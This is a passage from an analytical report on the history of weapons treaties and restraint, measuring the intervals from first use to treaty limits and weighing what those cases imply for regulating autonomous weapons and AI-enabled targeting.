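| Armed drones | 2001 | 2001 | 1987 (exports, voluntary) | none | none | at least 25 | – |
| Cyberweapons | 2005 (built) | 2010 | 2015 (voluntary) | none | none | at least 16 | – |
| Autonomous weapons | 2020 (reported) | none yet | 2019 (voluntary) | none | none | at least 6 | – |
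| AI-enabled targeting | 2021 | 2021 | 2023 (voluntary) | none | none | at least 5 | – |

The ban on using gas came in 1925, ten years after Ypres. The full ban followed in 1992, 77 years after Ypres, or 78 if counted to its signing. The ban on cluster munitions came 63 years after the end of the Second World War, or about 65 years after their first use in that war, but the treaty talks took only fifteen months, from February 2007 to May 2008. The ban on blinding lasers came before any confirmed attack with a weapon built to blind.

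Several entries are matters of judgement. Autonomous weapons have no agreed date of first large-scale use, so their interval starts with the unconfirmed reports from Libya rather than the homing torpedoes of 1943. The list includes the software used in Gaza in 2021, although it is not itself a weapon, because leaving it out would understate the number of unregulated cases.

The median interval for the eleven weapons with a treaty limit is 15 years, the interval for submarines. If every interval started from the first recorded use instead, the median would be 37 years, because armies used landmines and cluster munitions on a small scale long before they used them widely.

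The four full bans in the table took 58, 63, 72 and 77 years, but a ban can come sooner. The 1972 convention on germ weapons, which is not in the table, banned possession only about thirty years after Japan used them in China.

### The weapons that studies leave out

The median of 15 years makes norms of restraint appear to have formed faster than they did, partly because people who study restraint usually start from a list of treaties. A 2026 essay by Human Rights Watch describes a recurring sequence in which a new weapon causes a disaster, outrage follows, and new law is made. Its examples are gas, incendiary weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, all of which have treaties. The sequence is accurate for those weapons, but it does not show how often outrage leads to no new law.

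Scharre and Lamberth do better, because their list of more than forty attempts at arms control includes failures such as the submarine rules. But it still covers only attempts, and it omits tanks and machine guns because no government got far enough with a proposal to restrict them. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control between states "the exception rather than the rule".

A fairer sample would start with weapons that governments considered restricting, whether or not they did. Rosert provides one. When talks on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began in 1978, governments had proposed limits on seven kinds of weapon. Three got protocols in 1980: landmines, incendiary weapons, and weapons that wound with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Cluster munitions got a treaty in 2008. Fuel-air explosives (which ignite a cloud of fuel), flechettes (small metal darts) and small-calibre rifle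 ammunition still have no treaty limits of their own, 48 years after the talks began.

Three of the seven succeeded at once, one succeeded after thirty years, and three have not succeeded. The overall success rate is probably even lower than this sample suggests, because a weapon had to attract a sponsor to be on the agenda. Scholars have only recently begun to study failed norms, and Rosert lists a handful of such studies, nearly all published since 2007.

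### The cases that are still open

The record also looks fast because the median of 15 years leaves out the four weapons in the table that still have no treaty. So far they have gone 5, 6, 16 and 25 years without one. Adding these figures to the list leaves the median at 15, because two are shorter and two are longer, but it treats each weapon as if it had received a treaty today. If none of the four ever gets one, they all count as longer than the other intervals and the median rises to 41.

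Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and usually handle it with the Kaplan–Meier method. For each interval at which a treaty arrived, the method calculates the share of weapons still waiting that received one. A weapon that still has no treaty counts as waiting until its present age, then drops out. Just after year 15, an estimated 56 per cent of weapons still have no treaty limit. By year 35, when napalm gets its protocol, only five weapons remain under observation. The estimate then falls to 45 per cent, so the median is 35 years, more than twice the original figure.

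The next table repeats the calculation with the three weapons that governments passed over in 1980, each entered as "at least 48 years", counted from 1978. The actual intervals are longer, because American forces had already used all three in Vietnam.

| Weapons counted | Number | Median if open cases got a treaty today | Kaplan–Meier median | Median if open cases never get one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
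| Only those with a treaty limit | 11 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Plus the four open cases | 15 | 15 | 35 | 41 |
| Plus the three passed over in 1980 | 18 | 20.5 | 41 | 62.5 |

The Kaplan–Meier figure assumes that the open cases will behave like the settled ones, which is doubtful. States may have left drones without a treaty because they find them useful, in which case the real wait is longer than the estimate. By contrast, states have had little time to agree on a treaty for a weapon that is only a few years old.

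### Why a dozen cases cannot support a forecast

The data are much too thin to predict that autonomous weapons will get a treaty around 35 years after first use. The eleven settled intervals range from zero to 72 years. Even if they were independent and randomly chosen, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for their median would run from 0 to 63 years, which is nearly the full range.

The cases are not independent either. States adopted limits on napalm and landmines together in a 1980 convention. Norway borrowed its method for cluster munitions from the landmine treaty, and opponents of expanding bullets relied on the earlier ban on exploding bullets. The eleven intervals therefore provide less evidence than eleven independent cases would.

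The median for the settled cases also depends on small, defensible decisions about how to date cases and which to include. It falls from 15 years to 10 if the submarine rule dates from the 1922 text that never took effect. Excluding that rule because it collapsed raises the median from 15 years to 22.5. Adding weapons with undetectable fragments, which states banned before armies had developed them, lowers it from 15 to 12.5.

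The intervals also ended in different outcomes. The 62 years for bombing ended with rules on how to use a legal weapon, the 63 for cluster munitions with a ban on owning them, and the 72 for nuclear weapons with a treaty that the nuclear-armed states reject. Anyone making a forecast would have to specify which kind of outcome they were predicting.

Eight of the eleven settled weapons in the table had no treaty limit six years after large-scale use began, so the lack of one for autonomous weapons is not yet unusual.

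### From a rule to lasting restraint

Armies can begin to hold back decades before or after a treaty. In the table below, lasting restraint begins when a state that had the weapon and some reason to use it refrained, provided most other states later did the same. Intervals in both columns start at large-scale use.

| Weapon | Years to treaty limit | Years to lasting restraint | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
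| Nuclear weapons | 72 | 5 | United States does not use them in Korea |
| Weather modification | 9 | 5 | United States stops seeding clouds in 1972 |
| Expanding bullets | 1 | about 1 | Britain returns to its ordinary bullet in the Boer War |
| Gas | 10 | 24, in Europe | Main European armies hold back from 1939 |
| Landmines | 41 | 58, among treaty members | Members largely comply after 1997, until the departures of 2025 |
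| Cluster munitions | 63 | 63, among treaty members | No confirmed use by a member |
| Napalm and similar weapons | 35 | none | Used in Iraq in 2003 and Syria until 2024 |
| Submarines against merchant ships | 15 | none | Rules collapse from 1939 |
| Bombing of civilian areas | 62 | none | Russian strikes on Ukrainian cities |

The gap is widest for nuclear weapons, where restraint came 67 years before the treaty. Judged by treaties alone, they would be the slowest case in the table. American restraint in weather modification also preceded the treaty, by four years. President Nixon had asked for a study of the subject in 1971, before any public scandal, and the study examined its diplomatic and military implications, according to State Department records.

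States agreed treaties on gas and submarines before restraint was established in practice, with opposite results. The 1925 ban on gas came fourteen years before the restraint of the Second World War, and most armies have kept to it despite breaches from Ethiopia to Syria. Many states formally accepted the submarine rules, but the rules failed within weeks of the war's start. They remain formally in force, and the UK government still lists the parties. Fiji confirmed its membership in 1973, more than thirty years after the major navies had abandoned the rules.

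Restraint can also start well and then fail. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Polish cities at once, but it and Britain largely avoided deliberate attacks on each other's cities for almost a year. On 24 August 1940 German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London, and Britain retaliated against Berlin. Scharre and Lamberth trace the collapse to accident, miscalculation and anger rather than to a decision that the policy was wrong. A researcher measuring compliance in the spring of 1940 might have called the restraint a modest success.

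The ban on exploding bullets has weakened more quietly. Armies later fielded small explosive rounds for use against aircraft and light vehicles, some of them well under the 400-gram threshold set in 1868. Watts concludes that customary law now probably forbids only rounds designed or used to explode in the human body. The treaty took effect at once and the core of its restraint has lasted, though in a narrower form than the text.

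Restraint sometimes develops without a treaty. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French soldiers were torturing and killing any German they caught with one. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union refrained, without a formal agreement, from deploying neutron bombs, which are nuclear weapons designed to kill mainly by radiation. Studies that begin with treaties leave out these cases as well as those where restraint failed, and including some of the informal cases would make restraint appear to form faster.

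## What shortened the interval

Governments banned expanding bullets one year after British troops began using them widely, but took 63 years to ban cluster munitions. Three published accounts try to explain such differences, but they rely largely on the same historical cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

### Three accounts of what makes control possible

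Watts argues that some weapons are easier to regulate than others, and he names six traits that matter:

- Effectiveness: States rarely give up a weapon that wins battles or reaches enemies that other weapons can't. Burning liquid gets into bunkers, which in his view is largely why states restricted napalm near civilians but kept it for use against soldiers.
- Novelty: The record is mixed. Watts cites the historian Robert O'Connell, who thinks officers readily accept a weapon with a familiar ancestor, as the missile has in the catapult shot, and distrust one without.
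- Deployment: States restrict a weapon more easily before their armies have fielded it. Once it is in wide use they resist a ban, though they may accept limits.
- Medical compatibility: States are readier to restrict weapons whose wounds army surgeons cannot treat by their usual methods.
- Disruptiveness: Powers that dominate with existing weapons try to outlaw new ones that threaten them, and nearly always fail. In 1139 a Church council banned the crossbow, which let common soldiers kill knights, and armies went on using it.
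- Notoriety: Public disgust helps, and campaigners can create it.

Watts concedes that politics, timing and personalities may matter more than any of these traits.

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) examines nine well-known attempts to ban weapons and asks which became law and also limited the weapon's use. She identifies eight factors that favour a ban. Four concern the weapon: it causes needless suffering, is indiscriminate, is not very effective, and can be replaced by another way to do the same job. The other four are a clear and narrow prohibition, an earlier rule, public concern, and the commitment of enough states, including the important ones. She gives little weight to claims about suffering and indiscriminate harm, because campaigners have made them about almost every weapon. She calls state commitment the best indicator of success, but this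 explains little, since a treaty is itself a commitment by states.

Scharre and Lamberth build on both accounts but count any restraint as a success, even without a treaty. They ask whether control is desirable and whether it is feasible. Control is desirable when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, so that a state would rather deny it to its enemies than keep it. It is feasible when the line is clear, armies can obey it, states can see whether others are obeying, and only a few states need to agree. Nuclear weapons fail the desirability test for the states that own them. Governments wanted limits on submarines, but crews could not follow the rules without endangering their boats.

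All three accounts treat a weapon's usefulness as a major obstacle to control. Scharre and Lamberth say that Watts and Crootof both consider it arguably the most important factor. They are right about Watts but overstate Crootof's view, since she declines to weigh her factors against each other. The accounts differ more on disruptive weapons. Watts expects attempts to control them to fail, while Scharre and Lamberth point to Cold War treaties on missiles and missile defences, which held for a time partly because only two states had to agree.

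### Testing the factors

The table covers the eleven weapons with a treaty limit on their use, ordered by the number of years from large-scale use to that limit. The entries are judgements about five of the proposed accelerators at the time states agreed each treaty.

| Weapon | Years to treaty limit | Little military value | Known mainly for harming civilians | Earlier rule on a similar weapon | Organised campaign | Leading owner gave it up first |
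|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets | 0 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Blinding lasers | 0 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Expanding bullets | 1 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Weather modification | 9 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Gas | 10 | disputed | no | yes | no | no |
| Submarines | 15 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Napalm | 35 | no | yes | yes | protests | no |
| Landmines | 41 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
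| Bombing from the air | 62 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cluster munitions | 63 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nuclear weapons | 72 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Low military value best explains a short interval. The four weapons that armies valued least came under a treaty limit within nine years, while the six they valued most took between 15 and 72 years. However, once armies have given up a weapon, it is easy to conclude that it was not much use. British officers, for example, valued the dum-dum bullet. Crootof's point about alternatives helps explain such cases, because Britain still had its ordinary bullet, and armies that gave up blinding lasers could still dazzle or shoot an enemy. A weapon's value can also rise after a ban, as the value of aerial bombing did.

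The six weapons known mainly for visible harm to civilians were the slowest to be restricted by treaty, probably because armies found them useful and used them widely, which also led to the many civilian deaths. Civilian harm does help explain when in a weapon's long history states agree on a treaty. States banned cluster munitions less than two years after Israel's bombardment of southern Lebanon. But the much heavier bombing of Laos produced no such rule, so the public and diplomats, as well as the victims, have to be aware of the harm.

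An earlier rule was in place for all six of the slow weapons and only two of the five fast ones. The difference is partly because a long wait gives governments time to make other rules, and partly because the table includes loosely related rules, such as the 1907 rule on sea mines in the entry for landmines. Earlier rules clearly helped with expanding bullets and gas, where negotiators used them against reluctant governments and experts. They helped much less with submarines and bombing, because the old rules suited surface warships and armies on land. A precedent seems to work best when the new weapon does the same kind of harm in the same way as the weapon the old rule covered.

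Precedents can also lead to odd results. Scharre and Lamberth note that police may use tear gas on rioters while armies may not use it on enemy soldiers, because the ban on chemical weapons covers its use in war.

### Campaigns, forums and leading powers

Most of the eleven treaty limits came without an organised campaign. Governments regulated bullets, gas and submarines largely among themselves. Campaigns mattered more for the full bans on landmines and cluster munitions. States adopted each ban five years after campaigners formed a coalition. Watts treats landmines as the best evidence that patient lobbying can overcome a weapon's wide use and military value.

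Campaigning does not always work this quickly. Crootof used nuclear weapons to show that public concern is not decisive, writing in 2015 that a ban "still seems out of reach". States adopted a ban treaty two years later, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so her broader point holds. Campaigners did help change the American position on blinding lasers, but no senior officer in the Pentagon would defend that weapon.

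When states left the consensus forum, they reliably produced a text. They negotiated the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons in settings where no single government could block them. But leaving also reduced membership. By 2015, according to Crootof, China, Russia and the United States had all joined the weaker 2003 protocol on explosives left behind by war, which states agreed by consensus. None of the three has joined the ban on cluster munitions. The case of blinding lasers shows that consensus can work when no major power wants to keep the weapon.

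Leading powers have rarely given up a weapon unilaterally, but when they did, a treaty tended to follow within a few years. The Pentagon renounced blinding lasers six weeks before the protocol that banned them. The United States renounced weather modification four years before the treaty against it, and germ weapons in 1969, three years before the convention that banned them. Conditional offers succeeded less often. The American plan of 1946 for atomic weapons and Hoover's proposal to abolish bombers both failed, although Russia's offer on exploding bullets succeeded.

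However, a state that gives up a weapon alone has usually decided that it can do without it, so giving up a weapon first is not really a separate cause. Crootof notes that the United States dropped its germ weapons research after concluding that such weapons had limited military value. Giving up a weapon first probably still speeds a treaty, because it reassures rivals and removes the most likely veto.

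### What made armies comply

Some of the factors that shortened the interval affect compliance differently. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that whether a rule is legally binding has little or no effect on its success. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War and on bombing in the Second. They have mostly kept to some informal arrangements, such as the Australia Group, which has limited exports of materials for chemical and biological weapons since 1985. Scharre and Lamberth still think a written agreement helps, because each side then knows exactly what restraint the other expects.

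A rule's simplicity matters more in war than in negotiations. The outright bans on gas and blinding lasers have mostly held. The rules on bombing and submarines, which allowed only some uses, broke down as armies and navies extended what was permitted. It is usually clear whether an army has used gas, but people can disagree about whether a factory in the middle of a town is a fair target.

A simple rule can still fail, as the fairly simple gas declaration of 1899 did within months of the outbreak of war. States may also be slower to sign simple rules, because governments want exceptions. Crootof thinks the United States might have joined the landmine treaty if the other parties had accepted its exceptions. She also suspects that the 1907 balloon declaration lost support because it covered "other new methods of a similar nature", which could include aeroplanes. Negotiators on landmines and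 cluster munitions eased this conflict by putting the exceptions in the definitions. The treaties ban all use of the weapon but define it to exclude certain devices.

Scharre and Lamberth attribute compliance mainly to fear of retaliation, writing that in the heat of war armies respond to the prospect of enemy reprisals and not to foreign disapproval. This fits the restraint on gas in Europe after 1939 and the brief restraint on bombing cities that ended in 1940. It doesn't fit the gas war on the Western Front, American restraint with nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or members' compliance with the landmine treaty, which forbids them to use mines even against an enemy that does. But most of those members have not had to fight off an invasion, and Ukraine set the ban aside after it was invaded.

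Fear of retaliation helped keep gas off European battlefields, but relying on the threat of retaliation also gave states a reason to keep their gas.

### Three hard cases

The three accounts disagree about gas, the most important test of whether a weapon's usefulness decides if states restrain it. Watts thinks gas never offered much military advantage, which would make its ban easy to explain. Crootof counts it as a useful weapon that states managed to ban anyway. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which restrict sight and breathing and make soldiers shoot less accurately, but they think most states consider this gain too small to justify the suffering and the likely retaliation.

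The view that military value explains restraint fits the record best if usefulness depends on the opponent. Gas was of little use against an equal with masks and gas of its own, but quite useful against people who had neither. The norm has been weakest where gas works best, as its use by Italy, Japan and Syria showed. American restraint in the Pacific is hard to explain this way.

Bombing is the opposite case. Governments and the public condemned air attacks on cities before, during and after the First World War, but condemnation restrained air forces very little in the Second. Watts attributes this to aircraft's ability to reach factories and cities that no army could. He adds that states have been especially reluctant to restrict aircraft, submarines and other means of delivering weapons. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that limits on bombing might have held if defences against bombers had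 been better, or if states had banned bombers altogether. Both suggestions are speculative. A total ban would at least have given governments a clearer line, but they refused one because they did not want to lose so useful a weapon.

Landmines are the hardest case for the view that armies never give up widely used weapons. Crootof cites them as a possible exception to the rule that states keep weapons that work, but also notes the argument that mines were losing their military value by the 1990s. The 2025 withdrawals from the mine ban treaty, by governments that again feared a land war, give that argument some support. But more than 160 states have stayed in the treaty, so declining military value is at most part of the explanation. The campaign against mines probably succeeded because it reached governments when mines seemed dispensable, and the treaty then made it embarrassing for most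 of them to change their minds.

### Treaties without the main users

Crootof argues that a ban is hard to call successful if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make and use the weapon do not. She accepts that such a treaty could become effective later if its rule becomes customary law, but thinks this unlikely without the most relevant states.

Adam Bower, a political scientist at St Andrews, disagrees. He argues that the landmine treaty created an international standard that has changed the behaviour of both members and outsiders, including the United States. He chose landmines as a hard case because none of the largest military powers had joined the treaty. According to Birdsall's review of his 2017 book, *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Bower thinks great powers cannot ignore the norm and have to respond to expectations they officially reject. Bower also cautions that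 some non-members have looked for other legal rules that would let them keep using mines in narrower circumstances. In his second case, the International Criminal Court, he found only partial pressure on states to comply.

American conduct is the best evidence for Bower's argument. CNA's *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024) describes how the United States followed most of the treaty's terms through five administrations without joining it, although some of this restraint began before the treaty.

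The restraint was also easy to reverse. In 2014 the United States promised not to produce or acquire more of the banned mines. The first Trump administration relaxed the policy in 2020, and it has changed direction twice more since. Stigma apparently forced new governments to take a position on landmines, but it did not bind them as a treaty obligation would have.

A statistical study summarised in Peace Science Digest, which covered many more countries, found that governments were more likely to use landmines if they had used them before or were democracies, and less likely when more states had ratified the treaty. The last result supports Bower, since wider membership should mean that using mines does more damage to a government's reputation. However, ratifications rose as the Cold War receded, so the result may partly reflect other changes. In a simple model, governments that signed were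 also less likely to use mines, but this effect was no longer significant when the model accounted for governments with little wish to use mines being the most likely to sign. These results suggest that the treaty may influence governments more through its total membership than through each government's own signature.

The evidence on cluster munitions gives less support to the idea that stigma influences states outside a treaty. None of the five states that used them in 2025 had signed the convention, according to *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T. Recorded casualties that year were the third-highest since counting began in 2010.

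Bringing in the main users does not guarantee compliance either, as the submarine rules of 1936 showed. Crootof's test also suits some weapons better than others. A treaty could remove many landmines without the great powers because dozens of armies had them, but only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a ban that none of them joins cannot remove any warheads. Yusupov (2026) reports in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that the nuclear-armed states have increased spending on their arsenals, nine years after other governments adopted the ban.

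## Which precedents fit autonomous and AI-enabled weapons

No earlier treaty covers a weapon quite like software that picks targets, so governments and campaigners argue by analogy. Supporters of a ban usually cite blinding lasers, while sceptics cite aircraft and submarines. Landmines, cluster munitions and cyberweapons also resemble autonomous weapons in some respects. Forecasts depend heavily on which precedent is used, and range from a quick ban to no treaty.

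### Blinding lasers

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch urged CCW members to use the 1995 laser ban as a model for autonomous weapons. It pointed out that opponents of both weapons feared cheap copies in the hands of terrorists and repressive governments. Before the laser ban, India thought existing law already forbade the weapon and Argentina saw a gap in the law, but both wanted a protocol to settle the question. Human Rights Watch also invoked the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 that appeals to humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" to protect people in cases no treaty covers.

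Crootof (2015) replied the same month in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. She merged her own conditions for a successful ban with Watts's into a list of twelve. Only one, an active civil-society campaign, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Autonomy is useful wherever people could not survive or react quickly enough, and some armies already had weapons with it. By contrast, blinding lasers had a narrow use, and armies that gave them up could still dazzle an enemy.

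Human Rights Watch had already conceded much of this. It accepted that autonomous weapons might transform war and that blinding lasers would not have, but argued that this made a ban more urgent. That is a good reason to want a ban, but it does not make states more likely to accept one. The record of past treaties supports Crootof on that question.

Autonomous weapons are also much harder to define. Common definitions cover missiles that home in on radar, some anti-armour weapons and automatic defences against incoming fire, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). Negotiators avoided a similar problem with lasers by banning only those meant to cause permanent blindness. Scharre and Lamberth think early bans are more likely to last if they focus on a weapon's intended effect, because nobody can predict the technical details. This approach is difficult to apply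 to autonomous weapons because their intended effect, such as destroying a tank, is usually lawful, and critics object instead to how the weapon chooses its target.

### Aircraft and submarines

Crootof thinks autonomous weapons have more in common with crossbows and submarines, which states failed to ban, than with weapons that were banned successfully. Like early aircraft, they are improving quickly, and several powerful states expect to benefit from them. Scharre and Lamberth see the closest parallel to military AI in the decades around 1900, when armies adopted the products of the industrial revolution. A pledge to use "no AI" in war would be as impractical as a pledge of no industrialisation would have been then. States did agree to restrict particular uses of industrial technology, but it took repeated negotiation. The leading powers met to discuss arms control in seventeen years between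 1874 and 1938, and several of the resulting agreements failed in wartime.

Submarines are an especially close precedent in one respect, because requiring them to warn merchant ships took away much of their advantage, as requiring human approval of attacks does for drones. A submarine's crew had to surface to give a warning, which exposed them to attack. The approval requirement similarly makes a drone depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. Armed forces under pressure will therefore be tempted to drop such rules.

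However, everyone could tell what a submarine was, so states could at least have banned submarines outright. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any modern weapon, and the weapon may look no different from outside.

For AI-enabled targeting, the 1977 rules on bombing are probably a better guide than any attempted ban. They leave aircraft legal but require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Targeting software usually runs at a headquarters, where officers could spend longer on each target if their commanders let them. That makes such a rule easier to follow there than aboard a submarine or with a jammed drone. But states took decades to agree on the bombing rules, and many armies have broken them since.

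### Landmines and cluster munitions

A mine attacks whoever sets it off, so some lawyers treat it as a primitive autonomous weapon. The Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* notes that General William T. Sherman, who encountered mines in the American Civil War, called them "not war, but murder". The 1997 treaty bans mines that their victims set off but allows mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, and many critics of autonomous weapons want to draw the line in the same place. The cluster munitions treaty does nearly the opposite, since it treats a munition's ability to find a target as an advantage.

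Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly cite the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions as proof that willing states can leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere. Each of those campaigns left after one failed attempt at a review conference, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*. The campaign against autonomous weapons stayed through two review conferences over ten years, partly because of the pandemic, and through a third in November 2026.

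Negotiating a treaty without the major powers would probably achieve less than it did for landmines, which dozens of armies owned. The United States, Russia and China are among the leading developers of autonomous weapons, and a treaty they ignored would mainly bind states with few of them. Natalie Nunn adds in a Lieber Institute essay that deminers can map and clear a minefield, whereas targeting practices spread through software, military doctrine and purchasing, and would be much harder to remove.

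### Cyberweapons

AI-enabled targeting most resembles cyberweapons, since both consist of software with many civilian uses. Scharre and Lamberth explain that rules on military software are hard to verify because a "smart" missile can look the same as a "dumb" one. Inspectors could examine its code, but a state could install different software after they left, far faster than it could build more missiles. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, contrasts this with chemical weapons, whose stocks inspectors could count and destroy. She also lists vague definitions, civilian uses and rivalry between great powers among the obstacles, and concludes that attempts at a ban usually collapse once a technology becomes central to military power.

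Governments first settled for voluntary texts on both cyberspace and autonomous weapons. If cyberspace is the right precedent, states will keep endorsing the principles on autonomous weapons while disagreeing about what they require.

But autonomous weapons are easier to investigate than cyberattacks. They are usually used in a known war and leave wreckage that investigators can collect, although the wreckage may not show who or what chose the target, as happened in Libya.

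### Has the best moment passed?

Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's harms become clear only once the technology is hard to control. Secrecy makes the dilemma worse for military AI. Armies have already spent heavily on targeting software, while outsiders still lack basic facts about its mistakes.

Renic argued for acting just before first use. In his 2019 post for the ICRC, he predicted that fear of the weapon's rapid spread would then win over undecided states. He thought a ban would do a lot to stigmatise autonomous weapons even if the United States and Russia rejected it. His forecast about undecided states has held up fairly well. Campaigners counted 30 states in favour of a ban in March 2020, and by November 2026 they counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The second count is broader, so some of the growth may not be real, but the trend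 is clear. The period Renic thought best for a ban has not produced one, because the United States and Russia can block it in the CCW.

That moment has probably passed for autonomous weapons in general. Battle-ready versions exist, and *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites several reports that Ukrainian loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, attack without human approval in the last stage of flight. The moment had passed for AI-enabled targeting by 2021, when Israel used such software in Gaza. There may still be time for particular uses that no army has adopted, such as letting software decide on a nuclear launch.

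Percy and Renic wrote in 2025 that the effort to ban autonomous weapons before they were used appeared to have failed. They still thought the work was worthwhile, because negotiators could reuse its definitions and its idea of "meaningful human control" if the weapons later shocked the public or disappointed the armies that bought them. Negotiators reused the 1923 draft bombing rules in this way, but only long after the Second World War.

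### Norms made by practice

Waiting may also make a later rule harder to agree on. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, criticise scholars such as Finnemore and Sikkink for assuming that norms emerge mainly from public debate. They argue that armies also create norms by developing, testing and using weapons. In their account, a practice spreads because it is efficient, becomes normal, and may eventually seem right. Their main example is the American drone programme. Drones kept American troops out of danger and had a reputation for precision, and in a 2013 poll 75 per cent of American voters approved of using them against people and other targets considered a threat.

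By the same process, routine use of autonomous functions could lower the accepted standard of human control without any government announcing a change. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts looked for evidence of this in 28 air defence systems. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode 2021) reports that decades of use had gradually reduced human control over particular decisions to fire. One reason is that many of these systems work too fast for their operators to think a decision through. The study also analyses disasters, including Iran's shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020.

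Bode's sources are probably most detailed on failures, because, as she said in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, crises such as attacks on friendly forces often led people to speak more openly about how the systems worked. Air defence crews also have only seconds to respond to incoming missiles, so weak human control may reflect the task rather than a falling standard. The Israeli officer who spent about twenty seconds on each target in Gaza is a clearer example of a falling standard, if his account is accurate, because the people on the list did not pose the immediate threat that an incoming missile does.

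In an earlier article, Bode and Huelss (2017) cite the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War, which undermined an agreed norm. That case is better evidence that open violations can destroy a norm than that quiet habits can create one. Still, their argument applies to a weakness in the diplomatic progress so far. Bode notes in a paper published by HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, that several international initiatives now recognise human control as a principle. If governments endorse the principle without defining it, armies will define it by what they do. In June 2026 Bode urged diplomats in Geneva to pay more attention to what she calls human agency, an aspect of human control that she thinks they have overlooked (Bode, 2026, in *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain*).

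### The campaign's arguments and public opinion

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has borrowed heavily from the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, including the argument that the weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that this argument would make autonomous weapons acceptable once they can tell the difference. Just Security similarly argues that better treatment for blindness will weaken the case for the ban on blinding lasers. Rosert and Sauer advise campaigners to put human dignity first, because the objection to letting a machine decide to kill a person does not depend on the machine's accuracy.

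The older campaigns also had simpler stories to tell. Most people dread blindness, which helped the case against blinding lasers, and photographs of people who had lost their legs made landmines easy to condemn. Autonomous weapons cause the same wounds as other weapons and have no widely recognised victims, and the phrase "killer robots" sounds like science fiction. In the first years of the talks, no single government led on autonomous weapons as Canada had on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions.

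In surveys, most people say they oppose autonomous weapons. A 2013 survey by Charli Carpenter found 55 per cent of Americans opposed and 26 per cent in favour. An Ipsos poll for the campaign, published in 2021, found 61 per cent opposed and 21 per cent in favour across 28 countries. About two-thirds of those opponents agreed that machines should not be allowed to kill, which supports Rosert and Sauer's advice.

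These answers depend a good deal on the question. In two survey experiments on Americans, reported in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that support for developing the weapons rose significantly when he told people that other countries or armed groups might build them. People were also much more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, found that Americans' attitudes depended significantly on whether they thought the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones, but found only limited evidence that concern for dignity mattered. That second finding counts against Rosert and Sauer's advice, at least as a way to persuade the American public. As with nuclear weapons, public opposition may weaken in a war with heavy losses.

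### Scoring the two weapons

The next table applies the five accelerators drawn from past treaties, plus two conditions that Scharre and Lamberth consider important for lasting restraint. It includes blinding lasers for comparison. The entries are judgements.

| Factor | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons | AI-enabled targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little military value | yes | no | no |
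| Known mainly for harming civilians | no | no | partly, since Gaza |
| Earlier rule on a similar weapon | no | partly (landmines) | partly (bombing) |
| Organised campaign | yes | yes | no separate one |
| Leading owner gave it up first | yes | no | no |
| Clear line between allowed and banned | yes | disputed | no |
| Rivals can check compliance | partly | rarely | hardly ever |

The only thing autonomous weapons have in common with blinding lasers is a campaign to restrict them. They lack the two factors most closely linked to quick treaties, which are low military value and a leading state willing to go first. They probably belong with the highly valued weapons, which took the longest to come under a treaty limit.

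The outlook for a treaty on AI-enabled targeting is worse. No negotiations cover it, and it is hard to say where ordinary intelligence software ends and targeting software begins. People already associate AI-enabled targeting, unlike autonomous weapons, with civilian deaths, and such deaths have prompted rules in the past. But the officers' accounts from Gaza and the strike on the school in Minab have led to no serious proposal for a treaty.

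### Narrower rules

In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard criticizes governments for acting as if the only choice were a comprehensive treaty or nothing. His research at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found policymakers weighing many options in between, including political declarations and guidance on existing law. Some of them fear that a modest text would prevent a stronger one. The record is mixed. The weak landmine rules of 1980 did not prevent a full ban, but they may have delayed action on cluster munitions.

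**Weapons that target people.** Nunn proposes banning systems that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and regulating other autonomous functions. The ban would still allow ships to defend themselves against missiles, much as the laser protocol still allowed range-finders. The main objection is that armies want weapons that target people, since many attacks in Ukraine now come from small groups on foot. A rule that allowed attacks on vehicles would also permit a machine to kill the people inside them.

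In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer favours a binding obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. This avoids having to define a class of weapon and could also cover targeting software. But states would instead dispute what counts as "meaningful", and armies would be tempted to interpret it loosely when jamming cuts their radio link to a weapon.

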